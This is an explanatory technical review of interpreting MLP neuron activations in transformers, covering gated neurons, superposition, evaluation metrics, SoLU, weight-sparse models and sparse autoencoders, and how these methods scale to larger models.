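# Interpreting MLP activations in transformers, and how well the methods hold up in larger models

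## What an MLP layer computes and why its activations are hard to read

Language models such as Claude, GPT and Llama are transformers, which are neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with two parts. The attention layer moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron; many papers say "feed-forward layer") then processes each position separately, through a wide hidden layer whose units are called neurons. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts. For several years, most of them thought neurons were a bad place to start, even though neurons are the obvious choice, being the smallest parts that the network's design already defines.

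### From the residual stream and back

At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as a learned vector for the token, and every layer adds something to it. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the change across one block as

$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

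where $a^l$ is the output of the attention layer and $f^l$ the output of the MLP layer. After the last block, a final matrix turns the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary (a logit), and the model converts these scores into probabilities.

The plain version of an MLP layer multiplies by a matrix, applies a simple function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Leaving out bias terms, and writing $x$ for the residual stream after the rescaling that most models apply first, the output is

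$$y = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

The hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ belongs to one neuron, and its product with $x$ measures how far the stream points in that row's direction. Applying the nonlinearity $\sigma$ to this product gives the neuron's value, or activation, $a_i$. The simplest choice of $\sigma$, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

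The second matrix has one column per neuron, $w_i$, and multiplying by it amounts to a weighted sum, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell out:

$$y = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

So each neuron adds the same vector $w_i$ to the residual stream at every token, scaled by the neuron's activation at that token. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour in a particular way.

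This picture has an older name, the key-value memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) proposed that the input row is a key that matches some pattern in the text, and that the output column is a value that stands for the tokens likely to follow that pattern. The sum above is algebra and holds for any MLP layer, trained or random, but it is a conjecture that the keys in trained models match patterns a person would recognise. Most of the dispute over neurons concerns that conjecture.

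### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most current models use a gated MLP layer instead. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer replaced the first half of the MLP with the elementwise product of two linear projections of the input, one of which usually passes through a nonlinear function first. One version, SwiGLU, is now common, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use it. Google's Gemma-2 uses a close relative, GeGLU, according to *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025). Developers adopted gating because it performed better, without considering whether the activations would be easy to read. Nobody had a good theory of why it worked, and Shazeer credited "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) quotes his remark and says the reasons are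 still poorly understood.

A gated neuron has two input vectors, $\text{gate}_i$ and $\text{up}_i$, and its activation is

$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i, \qquad g_i = \text{gate}_i\cdot x, \qquad u_i = \text{up}_i\cdot x$$

with $\text{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$, which some papers call Swish. For large positive $z$ the function is close to $z$ itself. For large negative $z$ it is close to zero. In between it dips a little below zero, to about −0.28 at its lowest. The output is still the activation times one fixed vector $w_i$, so the weighted sum survives unchanged.

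Take a neuron in a toy model with a three-dimensional stream, with $\text{gate} = (1,0,0)$, $\text{up} = (0,1,0)$ and $w = (0,0,1)$. If the stream is $(3, 2, 0)$, the gate term is 3 and the up term is 2. Changing the signs of these two terms gives four cases:

| Gate term | Up term | SiLU of gate term | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 | 5.72 w |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 | −5.72 w |
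| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 | −0.28 w |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 | 0.28 w |

In the top two rows the gate is open, and the sign of the up term decides whether the neuron adds its output vector or subtracts it. If $w$ raises the logit of "north" and lowers that of "south", the neuron promotes "north" in one context and "south" in another. Real output vectors are rarely this simple, and the tokens that $-w$ promotes need not be opposites of the tokens that $w$ promotes, or even related to them. Several recent studies therefore treat each sign of a neuron's activation, or pole, as a separate unit. The labels "positive" and "negative" are arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both $\text{up}_i$ and $w_i$ doesn't change the neuron's behaviour. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) use this symmetry to classify the neurons of twelve models in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output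 Functionality*.

The two poles also respond to different inputs. When the gate term is large, SiLU hardly changes it, so the activation is roughly the product $g\,u$, and

$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

With $g = 3$ and $u = 2$ this gives $(25-1)/4 = 6$, close to the exact value of 5.72. With $u = -2$ it gives −6. So a strong positive activation means the stream lies along the sum of the two input vectors, and a strong negative activation means it lies along their difference. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that these two directions are approximately orthogonal and counts every gated neuron as two features with opposite output vectors.

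An analyst who looks only at the largest positive activations can miss what a gated neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting $w$. An automated description of the contexts in which the neuron fires does not mention John.

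Even splitting a neuron's activations by sign can be too coarse, because the activation is positive both when the gate and up terms are positive and when both are negative. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined a last-layer neuron of OLMo-7B whose output vector closely matches the token "again". On 67.7% of tokens, the gate term was positive and the up term negative, and the strongest of these cases came before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The link to "again" appeared only when both terms were negative, on 17.34% of tokens, often at places like the "once" of "once again". Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern when both terms were positive. The only readily interpretable behavior that fitted the output vector therefore depended on the small negative values that SiLU gives for negative inputs.

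### Activations, outputs and the special role of the neuron axes

The MLP activations are the values of all neurons in a layer on one token. The MLP output is the vector $y$ that the layer adds to the residual stream. Papers do not always make clear which they mean. One layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 poles. The down projection maps the neurons' values into the much narrower residual stream, so many different activation patterns produce the same output, and the activations cannot be recovered from the output alone. A method that explains the output may therefore reveal nothing about which neurons produced it.

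The nonlinearity also makes the choice of hidden units matter. In a purely linear network $y = W_2 W_1 x$, we can rotate the hidden vector by any orthogonal matrix $O$ and undo the rotation in the next step. Since $W_2 O^{-1} O W_1 = W_2 W_1$, the network behaves as before with different units. Ferrando and colleagues give this argument and note that it fails when a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. For example, ReLU turns the vector $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes about $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1,-1)$. The result therefore depends on the axes along which ReLU is applied. The elementwise product in a gated MLP also depends on the choice of axes.

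Researchers say that the neurons form a privileged basis, which makes training more likely to align meaningful quantities with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it. The residual stream, including the MLP output once it is added, has no privileged basis, so coordinate 1,500 of the stream, for example, is no more likely to mean something than a random direction.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

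Neurons often seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard example, described by Anthropic (2023), is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers found many more examples in language models. Shone and Dunlap add that researchers also moved away from studying individual neurons because representations appear to change from one layer to the next and recalling a single fact seems to involve many neurons at once.

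MLP layers are hard to interpret even in small models. *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), a set of informal notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, reported that the field had had "little success in reverse engineering MLP layers in small but real neural networks". Its example was classifying handwritten digits, which is about the simplest real task in machine learning. A classifier with no hidden layer is easy to explain, because each pixel counts for or against each digit, but with one hidden layer the neurons look inscrutable. The team had tried networks of one to three layers, with 16 to 64 neurons in each, and eventually moved on to language models. They suspected superposition but acknowledged that small models might be unusual. If they are, a method's failure on a small network is weak evidence about how well it would work on a large one.

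Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A feature here means a direction that stands for one property of the input or output, though usage varies, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies the word to any model representation of a human-interpretable concept. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but they can hold three features at angles of 120 degrees. If one feature is present at strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1 and readouts along the other two give −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so the feature is recovered perfectly. If two are present together at that strength, each of their readouts gives only 0.5, half the true strength. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are sparse, so that two are rarely present together.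 The number of nearly perpendicular directions rises exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces can hold far more features. Toy networks do learn such packings, and a neuron in one would respond to several features only because there are too few dimensions to give each feature its own.

Polysemantic neurons do not establish superposition, even though superposition would explain them. The hypothesis requires that features be directions and that they outnumber the dimensions, and a neuron can look polysemantic when either condition fails. For example, a network can multiply two quantities $p$ and $q$ by using the identity given above for the gated neuron, with some neurons that respond to $p+q$ and others that respond to $p-q$. Someone who varies $p$ alone and then $q$ alone will see a neuron fire for two unrelated things, although the problem has only two features and the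 network has more than enough dimensions for both.

Anthropic's notes describe a one-layer model trained to activate few neurons, whose MLP output replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it. One neuron fired weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", and no other neuron was active to separate the two cases. The model still predicted "was" or "had" after the weak firings and "acy" after the strong ones. It distinguished the two cases by the size of one activation rather than by nearly perpendicular directions.

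Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, argue that whether a neuron is labelled "polysemantic" can also depend on what counts as one thing. Their colleague Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026. An automated tool that looked only at the preceding text credited the neuron with unrelated extra jobs, when often it was detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. Cammarata goes much further than the study and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 altogether.

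Through most of this period, researchers usually responded to polysemantic neurons by no longer reading them and instead training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to break activations into cleaner units. That consensus has weakened. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons provide as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do, and the Goodfire and Anthropic studies followed in late 2026.

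### Yardsticks

Comparing these approaches takes numbers, and five kinds recur.

A language model's loss is the average negative log-probability it gives to the actual next token. The rise in loss after an intervention measures how much the intervention harmed the model's predictions. When Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, the loss rose by 2.9%. A rise of a given size is more serious when the original loss is low. Bushnaq (2024) points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0, because low losses take far more computing power to reach. A related figure, "loss recovered", compares a substitute for the layer's activations with deleting them, which makes the substitute look better than it is. If the original loss is 2.0, deletion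 raises it to 10.0 and the substitute gives 2.4, then the substitute has "recovered" 95% of the loss, even though the model's loss is 20% higher than it was originally.

KL divergence, $\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$, measures how far the model's whole distribution over next tokens has moved, where $P$ is the original model's distribution and $Q$ is the altered model's. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it captures changes in the probabilities of wrong tokens even when the loss stays the same.

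The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures reconstruction error within one layer. It is the squared error of a reconstruction divided by the variance of the true vector, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. A lower FVU does not always mean a lower KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction on their output. This gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders (wide, sparse substitutes for an MLP layer) but a much higher FVU. Evidently, some of what a good reconstruction captures does not affect the model's predictions.

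The number of active units, often written $L_0$, is how many neurons or learned features are nonzero on a given token. It is a proxy for the length of an explanation, and comparing two methods by $L_0$ means little unless their errors are similar.

Faithfulness under ablation asks whether a proposed circuit, a small set of units and connections, really accounts for a behaviour. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, set every MLP neuron outside the circuit to its average value and compute

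$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{s_{\text{circuit}} - s_{\text{bad}}}{s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}}}$$

where $s$ is the logit of the correct answer relative to the highest logit, "good" is the intact model, and "bad" is the model with every attention head and MLP neuron averaged out. With scores of 1.0 for the intact model, 0.2 for the averaged one and 0.84 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.8. The details of the ablation matter a great deal. Naganna and colleagues leave the attention heads and the first sixteen layers of Llama-3-8B untouched, so a high score credits the circuit with the late MLP computation and not with arithmetic from start to finish.

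### Four meanings of "works in larger models"

Rai and colleagues observe that many findings in the field come from toy or small models, and that these carry over to larger models only if those models form similar features and circuits. Whether a method carries over is a less precise question, because people use the phrase in at least four senses.

In the weakest sense, a method holds up in larger models if someone can run it on them at a reasonable cost. Anthropic had reached this engineering result by January 2024, having applied dictionary learning, the training of sparse autoencoders, to models with billions of parameters.

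A stronger claim is that the resulting units are still understandable, meaning that a person or another model can describe what each one responds to and the description holds on new text. Anthropic was cautious about this even for an eight-layer model, and asked readers to treat its feature labels like a biologist's field notes.

Understandable units may still fail to explain what the model does. Bushnaq estimated in 2024 that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Every feature in such an autoencoder's dictionary could have a sensible label even if much of the model's ability depended on the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Rise in loss, KL divergence and faithfulness are therefore relevant to this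 third meaning, while human or automated ratings of single features are not.

The last meaning is that the explanation stays small enough to use. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. Tracing a single prediction in the largest model means going through about twenty times as many neurons, even though Gemma 3 gets easier to explain as it grows when judged by the share.

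## Changing the architecture so that neurons are easier to read

Researchers can train a model whose parts are easier to read instead of interpreting a finished one. In 2022, Anthropic tried a new activation function for the MLP layer. It barely affected the model's performance, but it helped interpretability much less in the largest model and may have hidden part of what the neurons do. In 2025, OpenAI forced most of a model's weights to be zero. This produced circuits small enough to draw in full, but the method takes too much compute to use on large models.

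### Softmax linear units

GeLU, a common activation function, is roughly $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$ and acts on each neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer, which makes the neurons compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The softmax factors are positive and add up to 1, and the largest inputs take most of that total. In a layer of four neurons it works out as follows:

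| Input | Softmax factors | Output | Share of length kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 95% |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0.25 each | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 25% |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 46% |

The inputs in the top two rows have the same length, but the one on a single neuron passes through almost unchanged, while the one spread over four neurons loses three quarters of its length. In the bottom row, the two strong neurons reduce the output of the two weak ones almost to zero. A network with this activation function therefore loses less signal if it gives a feature its own neuron.

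On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues removed this penalty by following SoLU with a layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the neurons' values and divides by their standard deviation. The resulting models performed like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size, at scales up to 50 billion parameters, and training slowed by less than 1%.

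Some of the paper's authors tested whether the neurons had become more readable by rating them without knowing which model each came from. They compared SoLU and ordinary models at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers, using 60 random neurons from each model. For each neuron, a rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 text snippets in which it fired strongly, and marked it interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

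In models of 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons tested per model, that is a difference of five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the gain shrank. Neurons in the largest model may stand for concepts too subtle to spot in two minutes, or something about training very deep models may weaken the effect. SoLU also doesn't account for all of the gain in smaller models, because a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

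The results also depended on the raters' standards. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak activations, marked about 20% of the ordinary neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40%.

SoLU seems to have made the biggest difference in early layers, where the team had previously made almost no progress. Many neurons there assemble words from tokens or distinguish between uses of the same token. For example, separate neurons fire on "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Late neurons often convert words back into tokens. One fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", as in "stragglers".

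### What the normalisation lets back in

The normalisation that rescued performance also undermines the reason for using SoLU. Multiplying all the neurons' values by the same number doesn't change the result of a layer normalisation, so the denominator of the softmax cancels:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

The exponential still favours large values over small ones. But if SoLU shrinks a whole pattern because it is spread over many neurons, the normalisation enlarges it again before it reaches the rest of the model. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this let features pass through their models in small activations. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The test was informal and not blinded, but the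 author thought the effect was too striking to dismiss.

The blinded ratings could not have revealed this, because the raters saw only strong activations, measured before the normalisation. In a note added later, the authors said they had become more pessimistic about the metric. Once an architecture favours clean strong activations, those activations are a poor guide to what the neuron does the rest of the time. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when the normalisation let them through. The authors considered this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition.

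*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) removes the loophole with a hard cutoff, keeping the eight largest values in each MLP layer and setting all the others to exactly zero. Its model has five layers of 8,192 neurons and was trained on short children's stories. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 sampled neurons from the contexts that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new excerpts would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for random guessing. An ordinary model with equally wide layers reached only 66.7%, so the improvement came mostly from sparsity. The ordinary model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, so getting readable neurons at that loss required layers eight times as wide. Nobody knows whether that ratio would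 hold for models trained on more than simple stories.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Even a neuron with a clear meaning is hard to place in a circuit if it connects to every coordinate of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore limited the connections. After every training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept during the first half of training, and a zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also set a milder limit on activations, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero.

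When a model has so few connections, spreading a concept over many neurons or coordinates is wasteful. A person can therefore try to read individual coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special role in an ordinary transformer.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node in these circuits is a single neuron, an attention channel (one coordinate inside an attention head), or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the stream. An edge is one nonzero weight. An optimiser switched nodes on or off to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes low. Nodes that were switched off were held at their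 average value over the training data.

Circuits in sparse models had roughly one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Deleting a circuit's few nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

The clearest circuit decides how to close a Python string, which must end with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It works in four steps:

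1. The embedding of the opening token records in the residual stream whether the mark is single or double.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read this record. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the quote detector to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value from there.
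4. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections remain unexplained. Some nodes, but not all, kept a single meaning across the whole training distribution.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and the model closes two brackets if the average is high enough. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. Gao and colleagues found that the model made this mistake even without pruning, and that dense models of similar ability made it too. This is some of their best evidence, because the explanation predicted a failure that they had not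 used to develop it.

### Doubts about the pruned circuits

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this task. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes. A commenter on the post suggested that pruning a large network can produce almost any behaviour by deleting nodes whose effects normally cancel each other.

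Pruned circuits also behaved differently from the models they came from. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". If the two people always differ in gender, a circuit can succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori pruned on such sentences, then tested on sentences where both people had the same gender. The full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many circuits gave it nearly zero, so they were using a rule that the full model could not have been relying on.

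Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average, which made the circuits smaller and, according to Drori, possibly less faithful. The results are evidence against the pruning method, but only weak evidence about sparse training. They also cast doubt on the sixteenfold figure, which depends on the same kind of pruning. The bracket-counting explanation is better supported, because its prediction held in the unpruned model.

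In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each individual weight matters, without pruning the model. They set an MLP weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python rule describing them. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule held recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model reliably passed. In the fairest comparison, between two of Drori's models with the same architecture and training text, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

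Sparse training makes individual weights more readable, but most of the nonzero ones still fail the test. Some may fail only because the rules could describe little besides nearby tokens.

### The price of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units built for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap between sparse and dense models but not close it.

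Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments on eight-layer models with a residual stream 2,048 coordinates wide, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Within that range, a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists the size limit and the computing required as open problems. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a member of the team calls the computing required "terrible" and describes the need to train a special model as a downside. The team hopes to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look in them for patterns that larger dense models might share.

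### Reaching models trained in the usual way

Gao and colleagues connected the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one with four layers. Before every attention and MLP layer, one "bridge" translated the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translated them back. They also trained mixed runs, which began in one model and finished in the other, to match the dense model's predictions. They then changed a coordinate in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit to a coordinate that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These edits show that the dense model uses information matching the sparse coordinates, but not that it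 runs the same circuit.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each dense neuron ended up combining about 150 sparse ones, often with unrelated meanings. Compression can therefore produce polysemantic neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But ordinary models never had a sparse layer to compress, so the experiment cannot show that they became polysemantic in the same way. Some researchers suggest that ordinary models have become sparser by accident, through gated layers and mixture-of-experts layers, which run only part of the network on each token.

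Sparse connections may not require special training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a trained model's weight matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each unit between these matrices reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 Small and in Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, and generally needed fewer connections than transcoders did to reproduce the model's behavior on a task equally well. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in GPT-2 Small, and had to fine-tune the result. The method has been applied to much larger models than sparse training has, but it defines new units, so it leaves open whether the original neurons are readable.

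## Sparse autoencoders, from a one-layer model to larger ones

Anthropic's interpretability team turned away from redesigning models in 2023, after finding that neurons were polysemantic even in models where they typically fired one at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why with a toy model that has one on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

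The team decided to train a model in the usual way and take its activations apart afterwards.

### The encoder, the decoder and the penalty

The model was a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Bricken and colleagues collected its MLP activations on billions of tokens and trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them. An SAE is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce its own input. Writing $a$ for the vector of MLP activations on one token, the encoder computes a list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

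$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(a - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{a} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, which is a recipe of positive and negative amounts of the 512 neurons. The set of columns is the dictionary. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features, eight for every neuron. Training minimises, on average over tokens,

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

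The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second, the sparsity penalty, is λ times the sum of the feature strengths. Suppose two neurons often fire together with values 3 and 4. If each neuron has its own feature, reconstructing this pattern exactly takes strengths of 3 and 4, giving a penalty of 7λ. A single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) reconstructs it with a strength of 5, giving a penalty of 5λ. Frequent combinations therefore tend to get their own directions, and only a few features need to be active on any one token.

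The penalty also makes the SAE systematically underestimate how strong each feature is. With strength $f$ on that single feature, the loss is $(5-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 5 - \lambda/2$ rather than 5. Patterns weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappear. In notes from April 2024, Anthropic still listed this shrinkage as a problem to work on.

An SAE could also lower the penalty without becoming sparser by making every $f_i$ tiny and every column of $W_d$ very long. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the columns at length 1. In the April notes, the team let the lengths vary but multiplied each $f_i$ in the penalty by the length of its column, a change it considered its most important improvement.

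### One feature and its tests

One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. The feature does not fire on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fires instead.

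Bricken and colleagues then examined the feature's effect on the output. Because the model has only one layer, this effect on the logits is nearly linear, so they could multiply the feature's direction by the down projection and the final matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. Tokens used to write Arabic formed a separate cluster with the highest scores. This is better evidence than the activations alone, because the SAE was trained without information about how the rest of the model uses those activations.

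The results of two interventions were consistent with the scores. The researchers ablated the feature by subtracting its contribution from the activations, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens but better at predicting a full stop. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 and held features at high values while it generated a continuation. The text matched their interpretation of each feature.

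Examining neurons one at a time would not have revealed this feature. Its direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activity tracks the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. In a second model, trained from a different random initialization, the same method found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

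The Arabic feature is a favourable case, chosen because a computer can easily check whether text is in Arabic script.

### Ratings and the share recovered

To judge more typical features, one author rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The samples covered the whole range of activation strengths, to avoid the mistake of the earlier SoLU ratings, which used only strong activations. Ratings went up to 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form a hypothesis about it. The median score for features was 12, counting each range of activation strengths separately.

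Anthropic's model Claude also wrote descriptions of the features and neurons, then used them to predict which tokens each one makes more likely. Its predictions were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. That gap is much smaller than the one in the human ratings, which all came from one author of the paper.

As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. So the richer features in the trained model do not come from the text alone.

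Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept 79% of the reduction in loss that the MLP layer provides. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%, but it had 131,072 features, or 256 for every neuron, and the team warned that each further gain would take more features than the last.

In a replication published alongside the paper, Neel Nanda trained an SAE on a different one-layer model and measured how many neurons each feature uses. About 4% of features used a single neuron, another 4% used between two and ten, and the other 92% used many. Understanding the features in such a dictionary therefore does little to explain any particular neuron.

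### From the MLP layer to the residual stream

Bricken and colleagues warned that one-layer models may be unusually friendly to the method, because a nearly linear route from features to logits makes it more likely that features will be linear too. Anthropic's notes from April 2024 allow a rough check. The team trained SAEs with 131,072 features on a one-layer and a four-layer model, using the same penalty:

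| What the SAE reconstructs | Active features per token | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP activations, one-layer model | 39 | 0.07 | 96.4% |
| MLP activations, four-layer model | 70 | 0.13 | 92.9% |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 33 | 0.16 | 90.4% |

In the four-layer model, MLP activations needed nearly twice as many active features as the residual stream and still had about twice the error. Part of the difference could be due to width, since a dictionary of the same size has fewer features per neuron in a wider layer. The last column is a poor guide to which is harder to reconstruct, because deleting the whole stream does far more damage than deleting one layer's activations.

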